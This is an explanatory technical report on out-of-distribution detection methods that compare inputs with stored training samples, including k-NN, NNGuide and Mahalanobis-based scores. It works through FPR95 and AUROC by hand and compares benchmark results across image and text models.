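# Reference samples in out-of-distribution detection

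## What it means to score an input against training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input resembles the data a machine-learning model was trained on. It is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns one of its known labels to every input. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, will give a picture of an apple one of those ten labels. The network's confidence in the label is not a reliable warning either. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

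A detector runs beside the classifier and either accepts the input or flags it. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. In a food-recognition app, the detector might flag a selfie, though a wrong label would do little harm. In a self-driving car, it might flag a scene unlike anything in training, and the system should then hand control to a person.

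An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Image benchmarks apply this definition by class. An ID image shows one of the training classes, and an OOD image shows none of them, so a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier whose training classes include dogs. Yang and colleagues call a change of class a semantic shift and a change of appearance a covariate shift. Most work on OOD detection concerns semantic shift. They allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where a model may need to refuse any input that differs from its training data, including a blurry image.

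Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work, so they supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. For any fraction δ below 1, there must be a region of inputs and labels that holds more than δ of the OOD distribution's probability and less than ε of the ID distribution's, for every positive ε. Taken literally, this means the region has zero probability under the ID distribution, so the two distributions barely overlap. The definition is easier to satisfy than it sounds because the region covers labels as well as inputs. Huskies and wolves have different labels, so wolf photographs can count as OOD for a classifier trained on huskies no matter how similar the pictures look, even though the detector receives only the pictures.

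Researchers sort OOD inputs by difficulty into near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs, which resemble them little. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count other collections of everyday objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD sets also differ in visual style. Neither rule works well for ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost any object is close to one of them. For that dataset, Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them, so "near" partly means "hard". *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still follows this grouping and describes SSB-hard, 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet categories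 outside the 1,000, as near-OOD.

### The stages of a detector

The detectors in this report compare each new input with samples from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes one whose stages are easy to follow.

1. **Embed the training data.** The detector passes every training image through the trained network and records the vector of numbers at a chosen layer, usually the last one before the class scores. This vector is the image's embedding. For CIFAR-10 it has 512 entries, and the detector computes it once per training image.
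2. **Keep some or all of it.** The embeddings that remain for comparison form the reference set, or memory bank when the detector stores them. Sun and colleagues can keep all 50,000, about 100 megabytes at four bytes a number. Other designs keep a chosen subset, or only one average per class.
3. **Compare the new input.** The detector embeds the input with the same network and measures how far it lies from the reference set, in this case by the distance to the nearest stored training samples.
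4. **Score it and apply a threshold.** The score S(x) is the distance with its sign reversed, so that a high score means "close to the training data". The detector accepts x as ID when S(x) is at least λ, the threshold, and flags it as OOD otherwise. Developers typically choose λ so that the detector accepts about 95% of ID inputs, which requires no OOD examples.
5. **Act on the verdict.** The system uses the classifier's label for an accepted input. It withholds the label for a rejected one, or passes the input to a person.

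Scoring an input against training data assumes that OOD inputs lie relatively far from ID inputs in the embedding space, as Sun and colleagues state explicitly. If the network maps apples to the same place as birds, no choice of reference samples or threshold will separate them.

ID samples also provide only part of the information needed for the best possible score. According to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), that score is the density of OOD inputs at x divided by the density of ID inputs at x, and a reference set only provides information about the denominator. Ranking inputs by their distance from the training data is therefore optimal only under a further condition, such as OOD inputs being spread evenly over the space. Real OOD inputs may well cluster around particular classes, and a detector without examples of them cannot account for that.

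Judging a point by its neighbours is older than deep learning. *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000) ranked the points of a data set by the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour and declared the top n to be outliers. The same year, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues argued in *LOF* that being an outlier is a matter of degree. Their local outlier factor compares the density of points around an item with the density around its neighbours, so a modest gap counts for more beside a tight cluster than inside a loose one. Both methods looked for outliers within a single data set, whereas OOD detection uses the training data to define what is normal and then judges inputs that arrive later. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the name "OOD detection".

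### FPR95 and AUROC by hand

Results are mostly reported using two metrics, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting as one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

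Suppose a detector gives these scores to five ID and five OOD images:

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 |
| OOD | 0.85, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

FPR95 uses the highest threshold that accepts at least 95% of the ID images. Accepting four of the five images in the ID row would be only 80%, so the threshold has to accept all five, which puts it at 0.40. Two of the five OOD images, at 0.85 and 0.40, also reach that threshold, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

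AUROC compares every ID score with every OOD score, which makes 25 pairs. The ID images at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than all five OOD images. Those at 0.80 and 0.70 each score higher than all but the OOD image at 0.85. The ID image at 0.40 scores higher than three OOD images, ties with one and scores lower than one, which gives 3.5 points, counting the tie as half. The total is 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3.5 = 21.5, so the AUROC is 21.5/25 = 0.86.

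If the weakest ID image scored 0.15 instead of 0.40, the threshold would have to drop to 0.15 to accept it. Four of the five OOD images would then be accepted too, and FPR95 would double to 80%, while AUROC would fall only to 19/25, or 0.76. FPR95 depends heavily on the few lowest-scoring ID inputs, while AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD inputs. The two metrics can therefore rank detectors differently. When Sun and colleagues ran older outlier methods on embeddings from a CIFAR-10 network, the local outlier factor had an FPR95 of 40.1% and an AUROC of 93.5%. A method based on principal components had a slightly better FPR95, 37.3%, but a much worse AUROC, 83.1%.

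Papers also disagree about which group is "positive". The definition above treats ID inputs as positive, as do Sun and colleagues and, more recently, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues and *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) treat OOD inputs as positive. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because reversing both the labels and the scores preserves the order within each pair. It does affect FPR95, which under the reversed convention is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags while catching 95% of OOD inputs. In the original table, the detector has to flag every image scoring at or below 0.85 to catch all five OOD images. Three of the five ID images also score in that range, so the same detector on the same data now has an "FPR95" of 60%.

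Neither number reflects how rare OOD inputs are in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 40%. It flags 60 of the OOD inputs and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only about one in nine flagged inputs is OOD.

### Scores that need no reference samples

A detector can also compute its score from the classifier's output alone. The network produces a raw number, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel is the largest of these probabilities. The 91% figure shows that this score can be a poor measure of confidence, but it can still put inputs in roughly the right order. On the same digits and noise, it reached an AUROC of 90% because most real digits scored even higher than the noise.

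The division in softmax discards the overall strength of the network's response, since adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) keeps that information by using the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which is the negative of a quantity it calls energy. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number have nearly identical softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

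Both scores are cheap, because the detector stores no training data and searches through none. A reference-based score uses the embedding, which may retain details of the input that the logits have lost. Whether that helps depends on the data, as the AUROC figures (in percent) of Zhang and colleagues make clear:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
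|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Distance to nearest stored samples | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

Scoring inputs by their distance to stored samples gives the best results in both CIFAR-10 columns, two or three points above the softmax baseline. On ImageNet-1K, it is narrowly the best of the three methods for far-OOD inputs but about five points behind the baseline for near-OOD inputs. The size of the collection may not fully explain this difference, because the two halves of the table use different networks. Still, the results show that storing the training data does not guarantee better detection than the baseline.

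### Two separations

These figures mean what they appear to mean only if the experimenter has kept certain sets of data apart.

A detector needs separate samples for reference, calibration and testing. Training images make it look better than it is, because each lies at distance zero from its own stored embedding and the network was trained on them. A threshold set on their scores would be too strict, and the detector would reject more than the intended 5% of new ID images. A calibration set of held-out ID samples, used only to set the threshold, avoids this problem, and testing uses a third set of samples. The CIFAR-10 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues is large enough for this split, with 50,000 images for training, another 1,000 held out for tuning and a further 9,000 for testing.

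The other separation is between the ID and OOD test sets, which must have no class in common. Yang and colleagues require this of any benchmark. For example, if the OOD image at 0.85 among the ten invented scores actually shows a bird, one of the training classes, then the detector was right to accept it. Removing that image lowers FPR95 from 40% to 25% and raises AUROC from 0.86 to 0.975, though the detector has not changed.

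An experimenter can also build the overlap into the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines near-OOD tests in which the experimenter labels one of the trained classes "OOD" but leaves it in the training data. The reference set then includes that class as an example of normal data, so a detector that works properly will accept its images, and the benchmark will count every acceptance as an error.

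## Distance to the nearest stored training samples

Sun and colleagues' detector scores an input by the distance from its embedding to the k-th nearest embedding in the reference set. The method is usually called k-NN, for "k nearest neighbours". After the network embeds the training images and the new input, the detector computes the score in three steps.

1. Divide every embedding, stored or new, by its own length, so that all of them have length 1.
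2. Compute the Euclidean distance from the new embedding to every stored one and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
3. Take the k-th distance, r. The score to compare with the threshold λ is −r.

The score does not use the classifier's logits or the class labels of the stored samples. The detector can therefore accept an input because it lies near stored images of birds, even if the classifier classifies it as a truck.

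Suppose embeddings have only two entries, so every unit vector is a point on a circle. The reference set holds vectors at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, and k is 2. Two unit vectors separated by an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. A query at 25 degrees is 15 degrees from its second-nearest neighbour, a distance of 2 sin(7.5°), or about 0.26. A query at 90 degrees is 80 degrees from its second-nearest neighbour, a distance of 2 sin(40°), or about 1.29. With the negated distance as the score, any threshold between −1.29 and −0.26 accepts the first query and flags the second.

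### Why the embeddings have unit length

Without step 1, the distance depends on the embeddings' lengths as well as their directions. Suppose all three stored vectors have length 5 instead of 1, the query at 25 degrees is an ID image with length 12, and the query at 90 degrees is an OOD image with length 1. The second-nearest distances are then about 7.3 for the ID image and 4.9 for the OOD image, so the detector wrongly ranks the ID image as more likely to be OOD.

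Sun and colleagues found this pattern in real embeddings. ID images tended to have longer embeddings than OOD images, which made the distances between ID images large. In their ImageNet test, normalisation lowered FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points to 38.47%, so the unnormalised detector apparently accepted more than 99% of OOD images. That is worse than accepting 95% of all inputs at random, which would give an FPR95 of 95%.

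However, ID embeddings are not always longer than OOD embeddings. Müller and Hein (2025) examined 44 ImageNet networks in *Mahalanobis++* and argue that the pattern came mostly from simple networks trained for a long time. In one of their transformer networks, embedding lengths varied widely between and within classes. Dividing each embedding by its length also removes this variation, so it can be useful even when ID and OOD embeddings are equally long.

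### What k does, and what the distance estimates

With k = 1, a single odd training image can make the detector accept a whole region around it. If the reference set in the example also held a stray vector at 88 degrees, the query at 90 degrees would be only 0.03 from its nearest neighbour and would pass, even though its second-nearest neighbour would still be 1.15 away. With a larger k, an input needs more training samples nearby to pass. But if k is too large, the k-th neighbour of an ordinary bird image may not be a bird image, and the distance becomes a poorer measure of the input's immediate surroundings.

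Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 1,000 for ImageNet. These equal 1% of the training images in a CIFAR-10 class, 40% in a CIFAR-100 class and roughly all in an ImageNet class, so there is no obvious rule for choosing k for a new dataset. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as using the k-th distance alone.

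They preferred the k-th distance because it has a direct interpretation as an estimate of density. If k of the n stored embeddings lie within distance r of a point, the training data are dense there when r is small. Unit-length embeddings with m entries lie on the surface of a sphere, and a small patch of radius r on that surface has an area proportional to r^(m−1). Dividing the share of samples in the patch by its area gives the estimate

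p(z) = k / (c · n · r^(m−1)),

where c is a constant. On the circle, m is 2, so the estimated density is simply proportional to 1/r. It is about five times as high at 25 degrees as at 90 degrees.

The theorem of Sun and colleagues connects this estimate to the best possible decision rule. Let ε be the share of OOD inputs at test time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with embedding z is ID equals

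(1 − ε) · p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) · p_in(z) + ε · p_out(z)],

where p_in and p_out are the densities of ID and OOD inputs. The optimal detector accepts z when this probability is at least some chosen level β. Sun and colleagues replace p_in with the neighbour-based estimate. They have no information about p_out, so they assume that it is constant wherever the estimated ID density is below a cut-off, and zero everywhere else. The probability then depends on z only through r, and it never rises as r grows. Requiring it to be at least β is the same as requiring r to be below a certain radius, which is exactly what the k-NN detector does.

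This result depends mostly on the assumption about p_out, which fails when OOD inputs cluster around particular classes. The formula for the correct λ also contains ε and the OOD density, which developers don't know, so in practice they still have to choose λ using held-out ID data.

The theorem's guarantee is also weaker when embeddings have many dimensions. The theorem concerns the estimated density, which approaches the true density only as n grows, and part of the error bound shrinks with the (m−1)-th root of k/n. For CIFAR-10, with m = 512, k = 50 and n = 50,000, that root is 0.987, barely below 1. Unless real embeddings occupy far fewer than 512 dimensions, the theorem provides little support for the method at this scale, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

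### The results of 2022

Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with the usual cross-entropy loss and tested it on five OOD datasets of house numbers, scenes and textures. The main competing method was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class average after allowing for the spread of the data. On the same network, k-NN had an average FPR95 of 29.15%, compared with 37.94% for the Mahalanobis distance.

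The Mahalanobis distance did better than k-NN on three of the five datasets, including house numbers, where its FPR95 was 9.24% against 27.97% for k-NN. Its average was worse because it accepted 83.50% of the images from Places365 and 67.73% of those from LSUN, both collections of scenes. k-NN was more consistent, with no FPR95 above 48%.

Sun and colleagues also trained networks with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in the embedding space. This lowered the average FPR95 of k-NN on CIFAR-10 from 29.15% to 11.07%. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with k-NN had produced a smaller improvement, so the arrangement of the embeddings can matter more than the choice of distance measure.

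The ImageNet-1K experiments used the larger ResNet-50 and four OOD datasets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. On a contrastively trained network, k-NN had an average FPR95 of 38.47%, compared with 63.24% for SSD+, which applies the Mahalanobis distance to contrastive embeddings. k-NN was better on all four datasets. Searching the full training set increased the time per image from about 7 to 10 milliseconds, and searching a random 1% of it gave almost the same accuracy.

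k-NN's advantage over methods without a reference set was less clear. On an ordinary cross-entropy network, its average FPR95 was 54.68%, slightly better than ODIN's 56.48%. ODIN is a softmax method that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input. It did better than k-NN on iNaturalist, SUN and Places. k-NN's lead came entirely from Textures, where its FPR95 was 10.90% and ODIN's was 50.23%. k-NN's average AUROC was about one point worse than ODIN's.

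### Combining neighbours with confidence

Results like these are mixed partly because distance and classifier confidence fail on different inputs. *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs. A fox falls in the narrow gap between the two classes. It is close to stored samples on both sides, so k-NN may accept it, but the classifier's confidence is likely to be low. Far from both classes, the classifier's confidence can be very high for an input that resembles nothing in the training data, but k-NN can reject the input because it is far from every stored sample.

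The NNGuide method multiplies the classifier's confidence in the new input by a guidance term G. The confidence is normally the negative energy described earlier. To compute G, the detector takes the cosine similarity between the new embedding and each stored one, multiplies it by the classifier's confidence in that stored sample, and averages the k largest products. Stored samples with low classifier confidence therefore count for less.

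Suppose the earlier vectors at 0, 10 and 20 degrees each have a confidence of 10, and k = 2. The ID query at 25 degrees has a confidence of 9 and the OOD query at 90 degrees has a confidence of 12, so confidence alone ranks them wrongly. For the ID query, G is 10 × (cos 5° + cos 15°)/2, or about 9.8, and the final score is about 88. For the OOD query, G is 10 × (cos 70° + cos 80°)/2, or about 2.6, and the final score is about 31.

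Park and colleagues tested NNGuide on ImageNet-1K with five OOD datasets and four networks. The average FPR95 figures, in percent, were:

| Network | Energy | k-NN | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.0 | 42.7 | 27.8 |
| MobileNet | 88.7 | 74.2 | 65.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 38.4 | 54.5 | 34.2 |
| RegNet | 24.7 | 31.3 | 16.5 |

The combination beat both of its components on every network, even on MobileNet, where energy was nearly useless. The ranking also held when Park and colleagues replaced the ID test images with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes.

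Their formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It rules out a positive score only when the new embedding is at least 2 away from every stored one. This condition is almost never met, because 2 is the greatest possible distance between unit vectors. The formula itself gives a more useful threshold of √2, about 1.41. The cosine is zero or negative at that distance or beyond, so an input that far from every stored sample gets a score of zero or less.

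### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have tested k-NN on many more networks, and it no longer performs best. Müller and Hein ran it on their 44 ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the datasets, for four of the networks and for all 44. The last column shows their own method, which normalises the embeddings before computing the Mahalanobis distance.

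| Network | Max. softmax | k-NN | NNGuide | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 54.0 | 47.0 | 41.9 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 67.8 | 64.1 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training | 46.5 | 54.3 | 45.6 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT, SigLIP training | 45.5 | 28.7 | 26.1 | 28.8 | 24.5 |
| Average of 44 networks | 52.7 | 48.9 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

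k-NN remains better than the softmax baseline on 35 of the 44 networks, though by less than four points on average. NNGuide improves on k-NN for 41 of them. The contrastive ResNet-50 reproduces the large lead over the Mahalanobis distance that Sun and colleagues reported in 2022, but the lead disappears once the Mahalanobis distance also uses normalised embeddings. On that network, at least, the advantage of k-NN seems to have come from normalisation rather than from the use of neighbours.

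Neither k-NN nor the Mahalanobis distance is consistently better with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Sun and colleagues had found k-NN better on all four OOD datasets with a ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer. Müller and Hein tested six networks with that architecture, trained in different ways, and k-NN was better on three of them. The training procedure affects which method is better, so a general result for vision transformers means little.

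Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, isolated this effect by keeping the architecture fixed. They trained or collected 56 ResNet-50 models, all fitted to ImageNet using different training procedures, and ran 21 detectors on each. The pairing of detector and training procedure accounted for 21% of the variance in AUROC, far more than either factor did separately. NNGuide was among the highest-ranked detectors, but no detector was best in every case.

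k-NN had a different strength in their study. For the softmax baseline, AUROC fell from 90.7% when the ID images were ones the network had classified correctly to 67.7% when they were ones it had misclassified. For k-NN it fell only from 89.1% to 84.0%. A softmax detector partly detects the classifier's mistakes, while distance to stored samples is closer to a test of whether the image is familiar. Krumpl and colleagues recommend k-NN, among other distance-based and statistical methods, for networks trained with heavy regularisation, because the detectors that do best on a standard ResNet-50 often deteriorate there.

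*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) reports a less favourable result for k-NN. With the full ImageNet training set as reference, k-NN averaged an AUROC over eight OOD datasets of 79.5% on a ResNet-50 and, on two transformers, 77.8% (ViT-B/16) and 85.9% (Swin-B). The softmax baseline, which stores no samples, reached 78.8%, 79.9% and 85.0% on the same networks. Storing over a million embeddings therefore brought little or no improvement. Yang, Kim and Bahk were promoting their own detector, so they had little reason to tune k-NN well, but their finding that it has little advantage over softmax agrees with the averages of Müller and Hein.

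They attribute the weakness to hubness, the tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few points to be the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of others. An OOD input may seem close to the training data because it is close to one of these hubs. The explanation is plausible, but the number of dimensions cannot be the only factor, since the ViT-B/16 embeddings have 768 entries and the ResNet-50 embeddings 2,048. NNGuide did better, with 84.6%, 79.5% and 89.5% on the same three networks. The energy and neighbour signals it combines are less complementary than they look, since they had a correlation of 0.75 in a test with CIFAR-100 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data.

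k-NN doesn't use class labels, so it suits embeddings learned without them. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average FPR95 of 28.34% for k-NN on embeddings from DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, with ImageNet-1K as ID data. FPR95 ranged from 5.67% on iNaturalist to 43.25% on Places. The OOD images came from the same four sources that Sun and colleagues used, so the average is roughly comparable with their 38.47%. Some of the improvement may come from DINOv2's much broader training data, which contained 142 million images.

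Results are less encouraging on harder test images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images that are easily mistaken for ImageNet classes but belong to none of them. They ran 21 detectors, including k-NN and NNGuide, on eight networks, among them DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. Every combination had an FPR95 of at least 51%, and variants of the Mahalanobis distance performed best on six of the eight networks.

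### References for parts of an image

A single embedding per image is of little use to a car that must locate an unfamiliar object on the road. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2023) adapted k-NN to semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, by storing embeddings of small image patches. For each patch of a new image, the detector computes the average distance to its nearest neighbours in the reference set. This produces a map of distances in which an unfamiliar object should stand out from the road around it.

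With 100,000 stored patches, the search took only a small fraction of the total running time. On RoadAnomaly, a set of photographs with unexpected objects on or near roads, the method reached an average precision of 85.6%, against 78.5% for the best earlier method in the comparison. (Average precision summarises how many of the flagged pixels are truly anomalous as the threshold varies.)

Transformers were much better than convolutional networks here, whereas the results for whole images were mixed. Galesso and colleagues got the best results from embeddings inside the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates patches to one another, rather than from the output of a whole layer. Their detector requires a transformer, and it has trouble with very small objects because the map of patches is coarser than the image.

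### References for generated text

Text generators have no fixed set of classes, but their output probabilities can be compared with stored examples. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) uses these probabilities instead of embeddings, so its detector can be used on models whose internal activations are not accessible.

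RAINPROOF has the model generate an output for each reference input and averages the token probabilities over all steps, which gives one distribution per input. It does the same for a new input and measures the distance from the new distribution to each stored one. The smallest distance is the anomaly score, so RAINPROOF is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. Its distance measure is the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable parameter α. For α = 0.5, the divergence equals −2 times the logarithm of Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of token i under the two distributions.

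In an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, the two stored distributions are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). A new input with the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is close to the first and scores 0.02. An input with the distribution (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) has most of its probability on the third token, which has a probability of only 0.1 in both stored distributions, and it scores 0.81.

Darrin and colleagues compared this detector with a version that has no reference set and measures the divergence from a uniform distribution instead. They tested translation systems on the wrong language (such as Catalan for a Spanish system) and on unfamiliar subject matter, a dialogue system on other kinds of conversation, and the multilingual model BLOOMZ on German, a language its developers had not specifically trained it on. The AUROC figures were:

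| Test | No reference set | Nearest reference | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, wrong language | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Translation, new subject | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Dialogue | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| BLOOMZ, German | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The reference set improved detection most in the dialogue and BLOOMZ tests, but made it worse when a translation system received the wrong language. Enlarging the set beyond about 1,200 examples had little effect in the dialogue test. A person can also inspect the reference sentence used to reach a verdict. For the Catalan sentence "Austràlia no és Àustria", the nearest reference was the Spanish "La vida no es fácil", which has a similar structure.

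Darrin and colleagues also checked whether rejecting OOD inputs improved the remaining translations. They set the threshold to reject about 20% of ID inputs and measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. Rejection raised the average BLEU of the accepted OOD sentences by 6.4 points when the input was in the wrong language. It lowered the average from 43.3 to 37.4 when only the subject was new, because the detector rejected many sentences that the system translated well.

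## Distance to class averages

Instead of individual training samples, a reference set can hold one average embedding per class and a single matrix describing how embeddings spread around those averages. For CIFAR-10, with 512 entries per embedding, the ten averages and the matrix contain about 267,000 numbers and take up roughly 1 megabyte, compared with 100 megabytes for all 50,000 training embeddings.

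Lee et al. (2018) built a detector of this kind on the Mahalanobis distance in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*.

1. Average the embeddings of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from every training embedding the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance matrix Σ of the differences. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells record how pairs of entries vary together. All classes share this one matrix.
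3. Embed the new input as z and compute the score

S(x) = max over c of −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ expresses distances in standard deviations, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the training data vary little.

Suppose a class is centred at the origin and its embeddings have two uncorrelated entries with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, so Σ has 9 and 0.25 on its diagonal. The queries (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at Euclidean distance 3 from the class mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 3²/9 = 1 and 3²/0.25 = 36, which give distances of 1 and 6. Their scores are −1 and −36, so a detector with any threshold between them accepts the first query and flags the second. If another class had its mean at (0, 4), the second query would be only two standard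 deviations from that mean, and its score would rise to −4.

### Why Gaussian classes seemed plausible

The score ranks inputs by their highest density under any class if the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ. Lee and colleagues justified this model by its connection with softmax. Apart from a constant, the log density of class c at z is

−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

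Bayes' rule turns these densities into class probabilities by dividing each one by the total. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels. The remaining terms are linear in z, so the class probabilities are a softmax over linear functions of z, which the last layer of an ordinary classifier also computes.

Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work well on embeddings that are far from Gaussian. The derivation is more useful for showing that two inputs can have identical class probabilities even though one lies much farther from every class. The term that distinguishes them cancels out of the probabilities but remains in the Mahalanobis score.

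In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier. When they tested OOD detection with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as OOD data, the plain Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 45.5%, better than the softmax baseline (67.5%) but much worse than ODIN (13.5%). Altering each input slightly in the direction that raises its score reduced the FPR95 to 7.7%, and also combining distances from several layers reduced it to 3.6%. According to Müller and Hein, later work has mostly used the last layer alone, so "Mahalanobis" in recent comparisons usually means a simpler detector than the one that produced the best results of 2018.

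### Subtracting the distance to the training set as a whole

The squared distance is a sum over the eigenvectors of Σ. Each eigenvector contributes the squared deviation along it, divided by the variance along it. Most of these contributions may be unrelated to whether the input is OOD.

Suppose a near-OOD input is unusual in only one of 501 directions, where it lies four standard deviations from the nearest class mean. This adds 16 to its squared distance. Under the Gaussian model, each of the other 500 directions adds 1 on average, with a variance of 2. Their total therefore varies from image to image with a standard deviation of √1000, or about 32, which is twice the amount added by the unusual direction.

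Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. OOD images had clearly larger distances than ID images in the 120 directions of greatest variance. In the remaining directions, the two groups had similar distances, which made up a large part of the total. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second term:

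RMD_c(z) = MD_c(z) − MD_0(z).

MD_c is the squared distance to class c. MD_0 is the squared distance to the mean of all training embeddings, using the covariance of the whole training set around that mean. The detector's score is the negative of the smallest RMD_c.

Suppose the 501-direction data come from two equally common classes. Along the informative direction, their means are −10 and 10, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The training set as a whole has a variance of 1 + 100 = 101 in this direction. An OOD input at 6 contributes 16 to the class distance and 36/101, or about 0.4, to the global one, so subtracting the global distance leaves about 15.6. In the other 500 directions, the classes have the same mean, so the class and global distances are equal and the subtraction removes the noise. In Ren and colleagues' simulation with this structure, the subtraction raised AUROC from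 83.1% to 100%.

Subtracting MD_0 is equivalent, up to constants, to dividing a class's density by the density of all the training data. The score therefore measures how much better the input fits one class than it fits the data overall. The drawback is that if an input is 20 standard deviations away in a direction the classes share, both distances increase by 400 and the relative score doesn't change.

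The effect on real data depends on how the network was trained. For CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, Ren and colleagues report these AUROC figures in percent:

| Network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained on CIFAR-100 only | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained only | 67.2 | 79.9 |
| CLIP, pretrained only | 71.4 | 81.8 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 94.4 | 93.1 |

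The relative distance helped most when the embeddings contained information unrelated to the ID classes. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes much of this information, so the subtraction has little left to correct. On a genomics benchmark, the AUROC of the ordinary distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1% between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, even though the classifier became more accurate. The AUROC of the relative distance rose as the classifier improved, reaching 69.0%.

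Another option is to adjust the covariance matrix dynamically. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), this raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 68.8% to 79.8% in near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18.

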